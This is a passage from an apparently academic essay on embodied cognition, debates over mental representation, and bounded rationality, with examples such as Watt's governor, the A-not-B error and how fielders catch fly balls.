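The experiments count most strongly against the claim that people always finish choosing before they start preparing to move. Dekleva's monkeys prepared a reach while they were still waiting to learn which target was correct, and Grießbach's walkers had to choose mid-stride. But Cai and Padoa-Schioppa's monkeys did choose before they could plan the movement. Choosing before planning a movement is one way of making a choice, and it seems to suit situations in which somebody has all the information early and can act later. Laboratory studies of lotteries usually meet these conditions, unlike catching a ball.

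It is a separate claim that people value outcomes without regard to the actions needed to reach them. If that means effort never counts, the experiments with handles and footsteps refute it. Decision theorists did not need to say so, however. A wet walk and a dry walk already have different utilities in their tables, and they can add a crossed step in the same way. Leaving out some details, the equation that Grießbach's group fitted to people's choices has this form:

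$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 R + b_2 L$$

Here $p$ is the probability of going right, $R$ is the advantage in points on the right, and $L$ records which leg is swinging. The constants $b_1$ and $b_2$ measure how much the points and the swinging leg influence people, and $b_0$ allows for a favourite side. In the 2024 experiment, when both sides offered 50 points, a change of leg was enough to raise the probability that a walker with no favourite side would go right from about 15% to about 85%. The equation is a common economic model of choice in which an option is less attractive if it requires an awkward step.

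These results do not rule out preferences. The experimenters relied on monkeys wanting juice and people wanting points, and they could measure the influence of effort only because it competed with those wants. On the as-if reading, a regular trade-off between points and awkward steps is itself a preference. Fodor's reading also requires an inner cause that represents what is wanted and has a grammar. A firing rate that rises with the value of apple juice is a plausible inner cause of choosing the juice, but it has no grammar, and philosophers dispute whether such activity represents anything.

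The stability of preferences is more open to doubt. *Dual-task effects of walking-speed on inhibitory control and decision-making under risk* (2025) reports that people became more averse to risks and losses when they had to walk at an unnatural speed. If a person's attitude to risk depends on how fast she is walking, her preferences are not quite the same from one situation to the next. The effect may come from the extra care that unnatural walking demands, in which case a theorist could treat it as a temporary disturbance of a settled attitude. To tell whether it is, we would have to know which speed shows her real attitude to risk, and it is not obvious that any speed does.

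These experiments barely tested the pragmatists' claim that goals take shape in acting, because the researchers had fixed the goals beforehand. If a monkey became more interested in the apparatus than the juice, the analysis would not record the change. Even the walkers had less freedom than the setting suggests. In their third experiment of 2021, Grießbach and colleagues excluded 19 of the 54 participants for changing their number of steps too often.

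## The case for cognition without mental representations

Many neuroscientists would say the juice-sensitive neurons in a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex represent the value of the juice. A sceptic can reply that these neurons merely respond to the juice and affect where the monkey looks, and that explaining the monkey's choice doesn't require the word "represent".

Sceptics about mental representations make two separate claims. The narrower claim is that some intelligent behaviour needs no mental representations. Engineers and psychologists can support it by building a robot or writing a model that behaves intelligently without any. The broader claim is that no basic cognition has content, where "basic" covers whatever animals, infants and adults can do without drawing on language. *Evolving Enactivism* (Hutto and Myin, 2017) defends the broader claim with an argument about where content could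 come from. Someone could accept the narrower claim and reject the broader one. She might agree with Dreyfus that a tennis player needs no representation to hit a backhand, but think that a dog needs one to look for a bone it buried yesterday.

### Two ways to control a steam engine

A steam engine speeds up when its load falls or its steam pressure rises, which is a problem for a factory that needs it to run steadily. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared two solutions. One is an imaginary computational governor that goes through these steps:

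1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed, and return to step 1 if they match.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, then calculate how much the pressure should change and how far to turn the valve.
4. Turn the valve and return to step 1.

This device works by performing operations on inner states that stand for the speed and the pressure. The other solution is the governor that James Watt fitted to real engines in the 1780s. The flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. When the spindle turns faster, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The engine then slows, the arms sink, and the valve opens again.

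Van Gelder described the movement of the arms with this equation:

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\,\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, and the left-hand side is the acceleration of that angle. The engine's speed is $\omega$, and $n$ is a gearing constant, so $n\omega$ is the speed of the spindle. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the spinning. The second is the pull of gravity, $g$, on arms of length $l$. The third is friction at the hinges, which increases as the arms rise or fall faster. Without friction, the arms would keep swinging back and forth past their resting angle.

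When the engine runs steadily, the arms stay at one angle, so the acceleration and the friction are both zero. The first two terms must then cancel out, which gives

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\,(n\omega)^2}$$

For example, arms 25 centimetres long hang straight down until the spindle reaches about 60 turns a minute. They settle at 43 degrees when it makes 70 turns a minute and at 56 degrees when it makes 80.

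The engine's speed depends in turn on the valve, and therefore on the arms, so at every moment the speed of the engine and the position of the arms each help determine how the other is changing. Van Gelder used the governor, which he did not think had a mind, to illustrate how brain, body and surroundings might work together continuously and all at once, without inner symbols or separate steps.

### Bechtel's reply

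Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine, though he admitted that the idea is attractive at first. The philosopher William Bechtel defended the idea in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998). On his account, a representation is a state that carries information about something for a user. The arms carry information about the flywheel, and the valve mechanism uses that information. The flywheel's speed cannot open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form the mechanism could use.

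Van Gelder pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replied that the connection between the governor's arms and the engine's speed is too obvious to need the word. He argued that the first thing to point out to someone who did not understand the device would be that the arms register this speed.

Van Gelder also argued that the angle does not even correlate with the speed unless the engine is running steadily. If the spindle in the example jumped from 70 turns a minute to 80, the arms would take a moment to rise from 43 degrees to 56, and would already be moving the valve as they rose. Bechtel answered that representations can be late or wrong. A radiation leak detector might give only false alarms, because no leak ever happens, but its alarms would still represent leaks. He took this point from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds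 that what a state represents depends on its function for whatever uses it.

Van Gelder's deepest objection was that "standing for" is too simple a relation to describe how the governor's arms and the engine constantly determine each other's behaviour. Bechtel saw no conflict between this mutual influence and representation. A speedometer reading, for example, represents a car's speed even if the driver slows down because of it.

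Bechtel has the stronger argument about lag and mutual influence, but his reply about explanation is less convincing. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey demanded that anyone who calls a state a representation show that it helps explain how a system works by representing something, and not just by being a link in a causal chain. A gun's firing pin is designed to move when someone pulls the trigger, but saying that the pin represents the trigger to the cartridge doesn't help us understand the gun. The governor's arms seem similar. Once we know that a faster spindle lifts the arms and that the rising arms close the valve, we understand how the governor works. A street map, by contrast, passes Ramsey's test, because we can't explain how it helps a visitor find the station without saying that its layout matches the streets.

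The governor may be a poor example for a theory of the mind. In *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, Isaac thinks the debate relies too heavily on intuitions about the governor and suggests the MONIAC instead. This was a hydraulic computer, built by the economist Bill Phillips in 1949, in which water flowed through tanks and pipes as money flows through a national economy. The MONIAC worked as continuously as the governor and contained no symbols, yet its water levels clearly represented sums of money, because economists used them to work out what a change in taxes would do. Continuous mutual influence therefore does not rule out representation.

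### Robots, simulated agents and infants

At MIT in the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and his students built robots that acted without first modelling their surroundings. One of them, Herbert, wandered through offices and stole empty drink cans. The part of Herbert that detected cans turned the robot to face one, but sent no message to the arm. The arm monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped turning. Other simple reactions then guided the hand to the can. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. Neumann (2023), in *The hard problem of content and why we should solve it*, treats Herbert as proof that complex behaviour needs no inner representation of the world.

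Herbert shows that a robot can pick up a can without an inner record that a can is ahead. It could do this because the can stayed where it was. But a robot that needed to know which offices it had already searched could not find out by looking at the can in front of it.

Randall Beer studied a simpler, simulated agent in more detail. It slid from side to side as circles and diamonds fell towards it, and sensed them with seven rays. Beer used artificial evolution to produce a small neural network that made the agent catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. The agent scanned each object by moving back and forth under it, then settled beneath it or moved away. To find out when the agent committed to catching or avoiding an object, Beer swapped the shapes in mid-fall. The agent treated the object as the new shape if the swap came early and as the old shape if it came late. Its commitment grew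 gradually between these times, and Beer found no single moment at which it identified the object.

The agent's ability to tell shapes apart thus depended on its movements as well as its network. But its objects, like Herbert's cans, were present while it dealt with them. Beer and Paul Williams later analysed an agent that had to compare the sizes of two objects falling one after the other. The first was gone before the second fell, so something had to carry information about its size forward. They described this agent both with dynamical equations and by tracking the information its parts carried about the first object. The two descriptions complemented each other, which suggests that a dynamical explanation can be correct without ruling out an informational one.

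The developmental psychologist Esther Thelen and her colleagues applied similar ideas to a famous mistake babies make. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and a baby of eight to ten months finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the baby watches. After a few seconds' delay, the baby often reaches for A. Jean Piaget, who discovered this "A-not-B error", thought that babies of this age do not yet understand that objects continue to exist on their own.

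Thelen's group proposed in 2001 that the error comes from how reaching works. In their model, each possible direction of reach has a level of activation. The experimenter's movement at B raises the activation there, but the activation fades during the delay. Each earlier reach has left a small, lasting trace at A. If the activation at B becomes weaker than these traces, the baby reaches for A. The model explains why babies rarely make the error without a delay. It also fits earlier findings by Linda Smith, Thelen and others that babies make the error even when there are only lids to reach for and no hidden toy, and that they make it less often if someone stands them up before the B trial, so that reaching feels different.

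These results count against Piaget's explanation, because a false belief about a hidden toy cannot explain an error that occurs when there is no hidden toy. They are weaker evidence against representations in general. Gregor Schöner, who helped develop the model, and John Spencer argued in 2003 that stable peaks of activation in such models can serve as representations. A trace of earlier reaches is also a kind of memory, though it may be a memory only of how to move, not of the toy.

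### The hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin's broader claim does not depend on how many behaviours researchers can model in this way. They ask how a purely physical state could be true or false, and call this the hard problem of content. One can set out their argument as follows:

1. The information found in nature is only covariation, in which one thing changes reliably with another.
2. Covariation has no truth conditions.
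3. Adding a biological function supplies a standard of success, but still no truth conditions.
4. Content must therefore have another source, which Hutto and Myin find in social practices.

The rings of a tree carry natural information because their number varies with the tree's age. Hutto and Myin hold that the brain is sensitive to such covariation, and that this sensitivity keeps an animal's behaviour suited to its surroundings. They warn against imagining the information as a substance that the brain picks up, stores and passes around. Physiologists who measure how closely a neuron's firing follows a stimulus can accept this view, since they are measuring covariation.

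Few philosophers dispute the second premise. If a tree grows no ring in a dry year, a forester may get its age wrong, but the tree has made no mistake. The serious disagreement is about the third premise and whether a theory of content has to build on covariation at all.

*Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2021) defends Millikan's theory by distinguishing natural signs from signals. A signal has a sender and a receiver that evolved together, and the way the receiver responds determines what the signal is supposed to match. A honeybee's dance, for example, shows other bees the direction of food. If a bee dances for a spot 40 degrees to the right of the sun when the flowers are at 60 degrees, the others fly to the wrong place, and the dance is false. If a confused bee dances at random and happens to indicate the flowers, the dance is true by luck. We could not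 make either judgement about a single dance from a correlation between dances and flowers alone.

A frog's eyes send a signal when a small dark thing moves past, and its tongue snaps. On Millikan's theory, the signal is true if the thing is a fly and false if it is a shadow, and this explains why some snaps feed the frog and others don't. Hutto and Myin agree that evolution linked the frog's eyes to its tongue, but they deny that the signal describes anything, since its function may be only to guide the tongue. They call this way of being directed at something without describing it "Ur-intentionality". Mann and Pain suspect that so far the two sides disagree only about words.

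There is a real disagreement about how the frog takes the thing to be. The signal might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". In the frog's history these usually went together, so natural selection favoured snapping at things that were all three. Hutto and Myin conclude that evolution cannot give a state content, because content presents an object in one way and not another, as "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" present Venus in two ways. Mann and Pain reply that a state can be true or false without presenting an object in a particular way, and that Millikan explains cases like Ava's without appealing to ways of presenting an object. Roughly, on Millikan's account, Ava has two separate abilities to keep track of Venus and has not connected them.

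Mann and Pain's reply seems right about frogs, since we can call the signal false without deciding whether it means "fly" or "food". The belief-desire model requires more, though, because whether Ava points depends on how she thinks of the planet. A defender of the model who relies on Millikan therefore has to show that unconnected abilities can explain everything that differences in content explain in ordinary accounts of action. That may be possible, but the frog example doesn't help to show it.

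Nicholas Shea's version of the approach, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), is harder for Hutto and Myin to answer. Shea allows functions to come from learning as well as evolution, and he looks for inner states whose relation to the world explains how a system performs its task. One of his examples is the rat's hippocampus, where each "place cell" fires when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate each other, so the connections between cells match the layout of the place. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported that these cells fire in sequence along a route to a remembered goal before the rat sets off. This system resembles a map much more than a firing pin, so it has a good chance of passing Ramsey's test, and it is found in an animal without language.

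Hutto and Myin can answer that matching structures are common in nature and that a match does not by itself set a standard of accuracy. That is true when no animal uses the match, but a rat uses the match between the cells and the maze to get to food, and a mismatch could explain a wrong turn. It is hard to see what else a standard of accuracy for rats would have to include.

### Content from social practices

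Hutto and Myin accept that people have contentful thoughts. They hold that content arises when people take part in practices whose standards no one person controls, such as making claims that others can correct. A child who is corrected for calling a fox a dog learns that the right answer does not depend on her. On their account, humans developed such practices during their history, and each child has to master them.

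An obvious objection is that learning a social practice already takes a good deal of thinking, so the explanation is circular if all thinking requires content. Hutto and Myin reply that a child can be directed at foxes and parents without representing them, which they call Ur-intentionality, and so can learn to talk without already having contentful thoughts. In *Content, Control and Display*, Sterelny instead thinks that people's practices of interpreting one another grew out of more complex ways of controlling behaviour that already used representations.

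Other critics ask why the hard problem of content does not defeat the social account too. Hutto and Myin answer that they can draw on more sciences than their rivals, including anthropology and developmental psychology. But those who explain content by biological function can also draw on these sciences. Mann and Pain point out that trial and error and cultural evolution produce functions as well, so a commitment to getting things right might itself rest on functions. Marcin Miłkowski thinks that naturalists solved the problem decades ago. That claim is premature, given the continuing disagreement over what the frog's signal represents. Still, Hutto and Myin have not shown that their own account of content avoids the objections they raise against others.

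### Representation-hungry problems

Clark and Toribio (1994) object in *Doing without representing?* that the robots and the governor all had an easy kind of problem to solve, because their surroundings supplied a signal that could guide behaviour from moment to moment. They call other problems "representation-hungry". Some concern things that are absent, such as tomorrow's coffee, or merely possible, such as what would have happened if the train had been on time. Others concern things that are present but have only something abstract in common. The pope's ring, robes and staff, for example, all belong to the pope, but they do not look alike and give off no common signal.

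Clark and Toribio's animal example is the macaque. A macaque that grooms a high-ranking female tends to get her support in fights, so other macaques avoid fighting it, even long after they saw the grooming. Something in them seems to stand for what they saw and for who ranks above whom. Clark and Toribio argued that nobody had yet provided another explanation, not that none was possible, and that radicals were therefore generalising too soon.

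Radicals are still trying to provide one. Facchin (2026), in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, reports that proposals up to 2025, including Matej Kohar's account of non-representational mechanisms, have failed to persuade defenders of mental representations. He instead questions the assumption that if a thing is absent, information about it must be absent too. In his example, Benedetta lands at Malpensa airport, about 60 kilometres from Milan cathedral, which she has never visited. She has no mental map of the route, but she gets there by following signs, looking at metro maps and asking people.

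Facchin also answers the point about abstract things with examples of machines and insects. A car's spark plugs fire at a rate that depends on the pedals and the cruise control, which are physically quite different. Ramsey had argued that nothing in the plugs represents what these have in common. Female crickets pick out a male's song from other noises because their bodies let little else through.

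Facchin is right that people rely on their surroundings far more than the phrase "absent object" suggests. But Malpensa also has signs to the toilets and the taxis, and Benedetta follows the ones to the train because she wants to see the cathedral and thinks the train will take her towards it. Facchin replies that he doesn't need to explain how she chooses which signs to follow, because he only wants to show that the challenge rests on a false assumption. That may be a fair reply to the challenge, but her choice is the main thing a theory of action has to explain.

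The neuroscientist John Krakauer holds that most intelligent behaviour is non-representational. His example is an arctic fox, which survives without wondering what ice is. But he thinks people need representations to think deliberately about things like black holes or imaginary countries.

### Planning next year's holiday

Planning may be harder for the radicals to explain than thinking about absent things. Suppose a woman decides in October to holiday somewhere with beautiful beaches the following April. The philosopher Markus Schlosser uses such a plan in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency* to test the explanations available to radicals.

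Affordances explain how she steps over a suitcase, but nothing in her kitchen in October offers a swim in April. Jan Degenaar and Myin suggested in 2014 that to imagine something is to re-enact and recombine past perceptions. She may picture the sea in this way when she decides to go, but she doesn't have to replay her reasons when she gets up at five to catch her plane. Habit doesn't explain the trip either, because she may never have taken a holiday like this before, even if each step, such as calling a taxi, is habitual.

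Schlosser takes more seriously the idea that to make a decision is just to acquire a disposition. If a woman decides that she will invite a friend to dinner when she sees her at work, perhaps she has only become disposed to say certain words when the friend appears. Schlosser accepts this account for simple cases, but argues that it fails for the holiday because "somewhere with beautiful beaches" does not yet pick out any action that she could be disposed to perform.

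A radical could answer that she has acquired many dispositions at once. She will look up when someone mentions Crete, turn down a wedding in mid-April and start saving money. This answer is better than Schlosser allows, but nobody could complete the list, and its items seem to have nothing in common except that they serve the holiday. We could say that the pattern itself is her plan, which is close to Dennett's view, or that an inner state with the holiday as its content produces the pattern, which brings back representations.

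Hutto and Myin can handle this case more easily, because a woman who plans holidays is a language user and they allow her contentful thoughts. But they still have to explain how the plan connects to her body. Rolla, who is sympathetic to radical enactivism, points out in *Reconceiving Rationality* that contentful states must somehow inform and coordinate perception and action, which radicals say are basically contentless. The plan has to get her to the airport in April. Until somebody explains how it does so, Hutto and Myin's division between basic and contentful cognition has a gap where action theorists most need an explanation. Chemero, who rejects representations altogether, avoids this gap but has no contentful plan to appeal to.

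### The pragmatic turn and the predictive brain

In 2013 the neuroscientist Andreas Engel and three colleagues proposed a "pragmatic turn" in cognitive science, in which researchers would study cognition as a capacity for producing action rather than as the construction of an inner model that guides action later. Part of their case came from a 1963 experiment on development by Richard Held and Alan Hein. One kitten walked around inside a drum, harnessed to a basket that carried another kitten along. Both saw much the same things, but the one in the basket did not learn to guide its paws by sight or to avoid a drop until it had been free to walk about.

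The kitten experiment shows that vision needs action to develop, as Dewey would have expected, but not that the walking kitten developed no representations. Engel suggested talking about "directives" instead of representations. Directives are patterns of activity in brain and body that dispose an animal to act in certain ways. He also described cognition as growing out of a "prerational" understanding of the world. Rolla objects that this description keeps the old picture of rationality and adds a bodily layer underneath it.

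Shaun Gallagher treats Peirce and Dewey as forerunners of enactivism. In *Enactivist Interventions* (2017), he describes the brain as responding and adjusting along with the body and its surroundings. He regards imagining as a skilled activity, closer to pretending with a toy than to looking at an inner picture. This view of imagining is more attractive as an account of Dewey's dramatic rehearsal than of the holiday plan, because the woman's plan still affects her on days when she imagines nothing.

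Both sides claim support from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When the prediction and the input differ, the brain can reduce the error by changing the prediction or by acting so that the prediction comes true. On this theory, someone who reaches for a cup predicts the feeling of holding it, and her arm moves until she feels it. Representationalists such as Jakob Hohwy argue that the brain needs a model of what causes its input to make predictions, and that a model can be inaccurate. Jelle Bruineberg and Erik Rietveld read the same mathematics as describing an animal that keeps improving its grip on the affordances around it. On their reading, the whole animal fits its surroundings, and the "model" is not a picture inside its head.

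The mathematics alone cannot settle this, because scientists can describe a planet's orbit with an equation that the planet does not contain. Evidence that the brain runs its model when the relevant input is missing, as the rat's hippocampus seems to do, would favour Hohwy. In *Enactivism, Radical Enactivism and Predictive Processing*, Gärtner and Clowes (2017) deny that radical enactivism is a revolution in cognitive science and recommend that the field keep several approaches.

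The predictive theory raises another problem for the belief-desire model. When the brain predicts that the hand is holding the cup, the prediction is false at first, but the brain keeps the prediction, rather than correcting it, until the arm has made it true. Such a prediction resembles a belief in its form and a desire in its effects, so even a brain full of representations might not contain separate beliefs and desires.

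### Consequences for beliefs and desires

If some intelligent behaviour needs no representations, none of the three readings of "belief" and "desire" is completely refuted. Fodor's reading would be false of that behaviour. A woman who steps round a puddle the way the governor closes its valve would have no inner sentence about the puddle, but she might still have one about the bread she went out to buy. Dennett never required inner sentences, so he could still say that she wanted to keep her feet dry, as long as this helped to predict what she did.

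Fodor's view would face a much bigger problem if no basic cognition had content. His inner-cause reading would be false of animals and infants, and his account of adults would also be in doubt. He held that children can learn a public language only because they already think in an inner one, whereas Hutto and Myin think that contentful thoughts depend on public practices. Some form of the inner-cause reading could still be true of people who can talk, if their contentful thoughts cause what they do, but those thoughts would be less fundamental than Fodor supposed.

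Dennett's reading would also need to be weakened. Saying that a dog believes its bone is under the hedge credits the dog with something that could be false. If the dog's states have no content, its digging still follows a pattern and an observer can still use the sentence to predict where it will dig, but only the observer's sentence can be true or false. Dennett might not mind this much, but he would have to give up his claim that reliable prediction is enough to make the dog a believer.

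The as-if reading is compatible with both claims because it isn't about the mind. Van Gelder contrasted expected-utility theory with a dynamical model by the psychologist James Townsend, in which motivation rises while an agent goes without something, such as food, and falls once she gets it. In a related model by Jerome Busemeyer and Townsend, preference builds up as the agent's attention moves between possible outcomes, so she may choose differently when she is in a hurry. Neither model contains a sentence about food, but both contain a quantity for how strongly the agent is drawn to it. An economist could fit a utility function to her choices wherever they were consistent, whether or not that quantity represented anything.

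## What counts as rational if thinking depends on body and situation

Economists usually call a person's choices rational if a utility function fits them. People who discover their goals as they act may fall short of this standard, but that would not make the standard a bad one. Still, many critics of the belief-desire model want a different standard, and most of them start from Herbert Simon's work.

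### Good enough

Simon called stopping at the first option that is good enough "satisficing", a word he made from "satisfying" and "sufficing" (Mastrogiorgio and Petracca, 2016, *Embodying rationality*). A woman looking for a flat might want two bedrooms within half an hour of work for under £1,200 a month, and take the first flat that qualifies. If she sees twenty without success, she lowers her standards. She doesn't need a single scale for weighing a bedroom against ten minutes on the bus.

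Many economists regard this as ordinary maximising with the cost of searching included, so that she stops when another viewing would cost more than it is likely to gain her. But to find that point, she would have to know how good the unseen flats are likely to be, which may be harder than choosing a flat. Viale and Gallagher list five arguments by the economist Robert Aumann for taking the limits of rationality seriously. Most concern people's failure to maximise, but the last is that some conclusions of rational-choice theory conflict with a reasonable standard of how people ought to choose. Critics who want to change the standard of rationality need an argument like the last one.

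Simon compared rationality to a pair of scissors, with the limits of the mind as one blade and the structure of the task as the other. How good a shortcut is depends on where it is used. Taking the first adequate flat makes sense in a city where flats are rented within hours, but less sense where landlords will hold one for a week.

Simon also compared people to an ant walking home across a beach. The ant knows roughly where home is and deals with each obstacle when it gets there, so its path twists. Someone who saw only a drawing of the path might think the ant had an elaborate plan. Simon concluded that the path is complicated because the beach is, and he thought the same was largely true of human behaviour.

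Embodied-cognition researchers like Simon's example of the ant, but he thought of the mind as a symbol processor. In 1976 he and Allen Newell proposed that a symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. He and Vera later defended this view against researchers who studied situated action. The ant's body hardly matters in his story, although a crab would cross the same beach differently. Mastrogiorgio and Petracca add that Simon's successors describe surroundings by formal features, such as how much of the information is redundant, so a playground and a battlefield could have the same description.

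### Catching a fly ball

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is one of those successors. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had studied mental shortcuts, or heuristics, mainly as a source of errors in logic and probability. Gigerenzer asks instead where each shortcut works. One of his examples is a baseball outfielder, who would need to know the ball's speed, angle and spin, as well as the wind, to calculate where the ball will land. Gigerenzer suggests she uses the "gaze heuristic", which is to watch the ball, start running, and adjust her speed so that the angle of her gaze stays constant.

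Let $y$ be the ball's height above her eyes, $x$ her horizontal distance from it, and $\alpha$ the angle at which she looks up. Then

$$\tan\alpha = \frac{y}{x}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{y}{\tan\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ stays constant as the ball falls, $x$ shrinks in proportion to $y$. When the ball reaches her eye level, both are zero, and she is in the right place to catch it without having worked out in advance where that place is.

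This rule works poorly while the ball is still rising, however, because it can send a fielder backwards for a ball that will land in front of her, as McLeod and Dienes (1996) point out in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*. The rule that fits their evidence is to let the angle increase, running so that its tangent grows at a steady rate.

Suppose a ball stays in the air for four seconds and travels 40 metres. If we ignore air resistance and take gravity as 10 metres per second squared, three fielders who stand still will see $\tan\alpha$ change as follows:

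| Time after the hit | Where the ball will land | 10 m too far back | 10 m too far forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 2 seconds | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 3 seconds | 1.50 | 0.75 | ball directly overhead |

The tangent grows by 0.5 every second for the fielder in the right place. It grows more and more slowly for the one who is too far back, a sign that she should run forward, and faster and faster for the one who is too far forward, a sign that she should run back. A fielder who can keep the growth steady will reach the ball, because $\tan\alpha$ is then still a positive, finite number when $y$ falls to zero. If the fielder who is too far back instead kept the angle itself constant between seconds one and two, she would have to run another 23 metres the wrong way.

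McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers as a bowling machine 45 metres away fired balls that would land in front of them or behind them. In 39 of the 42 catches they sampled, the tangent of the fielder's angle of gaze did not depart reliably from a steady rate of increase. The fielders were still running when they caught the ball, unless they had only a metre or two to cover. When a higher arc gave a fielder more time to cover the same distance, he ran more slowly and again arrived just as the ball did. If he had known where it would land, he could have gone there and waited. This suggests that he did not know, though the experiment did not rule out that he knew and did not use that knowledge.

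Brown University (2010) reported similar behaviour in volunteers who chased fly balls in a virtual environment. *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching*, by McLeod, Reed and Dienes, extended the rule to balls that go to one side by adding a second rule about how fast the fielder turns to keep the ball in view.

Dogs seem to use a related method. *How Dogs Navigate to Catch Frisbees* reports an experiment in which two dogs wore small cameras on their heads. The dogs ran so that the Frisbee appeared to move in a straight line at a constant speed, a rule that other researchers had proposed for baseball players. When a Frisbee suddenly changed direction and a dog could no longer keep it on that apparent line, the dog began a new one.

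These rules explain how a fielder runs for a ball, but not how the fielder decides whether to run. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) conclude in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that people do not use the growth of the tangent to judge whether they can reach a ball. A fielder who leaves an unreachable ball to a teammate chooses sensibly, but the gaze rule does not explain that choice.

### Rules of thumb as optimal policies

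Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, replied that a fielder who follows such rules may be doing what a perfect maximiser would do. They simulated a fielder with blurred vision at the edges, a limited running speed and an uncertain idea of where the ball was going. At each step, it planned the run with the lowest total cost, took the first step of that run, looked again and made a new plan. In simplified notation, the cost was

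$$J = w_0 d^2 + w_1 U_N + \tau w_2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} U_k + \tau\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} E_k$$

Here $d$ is how far from the ball the fielder expects to be at the end, $U_k$ is the fielder's uncertainty at step $k$, and $U_N$ is its uncertainty at the end. $E_k$ is the effort of running and turning its gaze at step $k$, $\tau$ is the length of a step, and the weights $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much each term matters.

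The formula contains none of the catching rules. But when a ball flew 15 metres in three seconds and the simulated fielder started about six metres from the landing point, its run fit the four main rules in the literature, including the steady growth of the tangent, about as precisely as human catchers' runs had. This makes intuitive sense because, if predictions are unreliable and there is time to keep looking, the best plan is to watch the ball and keep correcting.

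The rules failed when the simulated fielder could not reach the ball by running backwards or sideways. The fielder then turned away, sprinted towards where it predicted the ball would come down, and looked round again on the way, as good outfielders sometimes do. It also relied more on prediction when its reactions were slow and its predictions were good.

The fielder simulation is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that a successful shortcut refutes maximising. Unlike a list of useful shortcuts, it explains why the shortcut works and when it will stop working. But it does not show that people calculate the best action. The simulated fielder replanned its whole run at every step, while a person might catch the ball along a similar path by watching one angle.

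Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, used virtual reality to separate prediction from the gaze rule, setting gravity to normal, 10% stronger or 10% weaker. Under normal gravity, the two accounts predict almost the same paths. Under altered gravity, the paths of the 11 people in the analysis fitted a model in which catchers continually predict when and where the ball will land, using what they see and an assumption about gravity. A gaze rule could not reproduce the pattern, even with extra adjustable parameters. In the best fit, people gave about a fifth of the weight to Earth's gravity and the rest to the simulated gravity.

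This is a problem for those who use catching as a clear case of skill without an internal model. It is less decisive about real outfielders, because the simulated balls met no air resistance and landed only three metres from where people started. Wind and drag make prediction harder, which is a large part of why Gigerenzer doubts that fielders predict.

The debate about prediction is also separate from the question of whether the body matters. Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, treat everyday movement as planning under uncertainty, and describe walkers on rough ground who choose their routes at least five steps ahead. The walkers accept detours to avoid climbing, and how far they will detour depends on the length of their legs. A theory of maximising can include this by treating leg length as a factor in how much effort each route takes, but the claim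 that the body does some of the thinking is harder to fit into such a theory.

### Four grades of embodiment

Enrico Petracca's *Embodying Bounded Rationality* (2021) describes four possible views of how much of Simon's theory should survive if thinking depends on body and situation, starting with the one closest to Simon's own.

The mildest view is "embodied bounded rationality". It keeps mental representations, shortcuts, and usually Simon's idea that being rational means being well adapted to one's surroundings. It changes only what the representations consist of. Simon and Fodor took them to be an abstract code, whereas on this view the brain forms them by reusing its systems for sensing, moving and feeling. When people call a stranger cold, for example, they draw on systems that also register temperature. Petracca thinks this reuse saves effort much as a shortcut does.

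The "body rationality" approach traces shortcuts to the body outside the brain. People have long used thumbs and feet to measure length, and they may find 10, 20 and 50 convenient for rough estimates because they have ten fingers. The gaze heuristic is another example, since following it requires eyes and legs. This approach keeps Simon's shortcuts and his standard of adaptation but relies less on representations. The finger explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a comparison with people who count in some other way.

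"Extended rationality" comes from the philosopher Andy Clark, who argues that a notebook can be part of someone's memory if it does the same job as memory in the brain. Clark still accepts mental representations for the tasks that need them. He also ties rationality to surroundings, but holds that agents rebuild their surroundings so that they need to think less. A shop that prints the price per kilo on every label makes its customers better at comparing prices without changing anything in their heads. The labels also change what we can reasonably expect of customers, which is why Petracca thinks that, on this view, people help create the standards they live by.

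The radical version, called simply "embodied rationality", gives up representations and computation, and most forms of it also reject adaptation as the standard of rationality. It reinterprets Simon's example of an ant on a beach, treating the ant and the beach as a single system that finds the way home. Shaun Gallagher's *Embodied rationality* describes a patient who could not recognise objects by sight. The patient called a picture of a clarinet a pencil, while his fingers began to play an imaginary clarinet. Gallagher argues that this kind of bodily performance is itself rational, and that reflective thinking is a skill continuous with it.

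It is not always clear where the radical version begins. Some ants measure a possible nest by running around inside it for a fixed time and leaving a scent trail. They later return, run around again, and judge the nest's size by how often they cross the old trail, since crossings are more frequent in a smaller nest. This probably needs no representation of the nest, but some philosophers call it reasoning. Rolla, who wants a rationality without reasoning, also counts the use of any such rule as reasoning. If the ants are reasoning, the radical version has fewer examples than it seemed to.

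### Evaluating while acting

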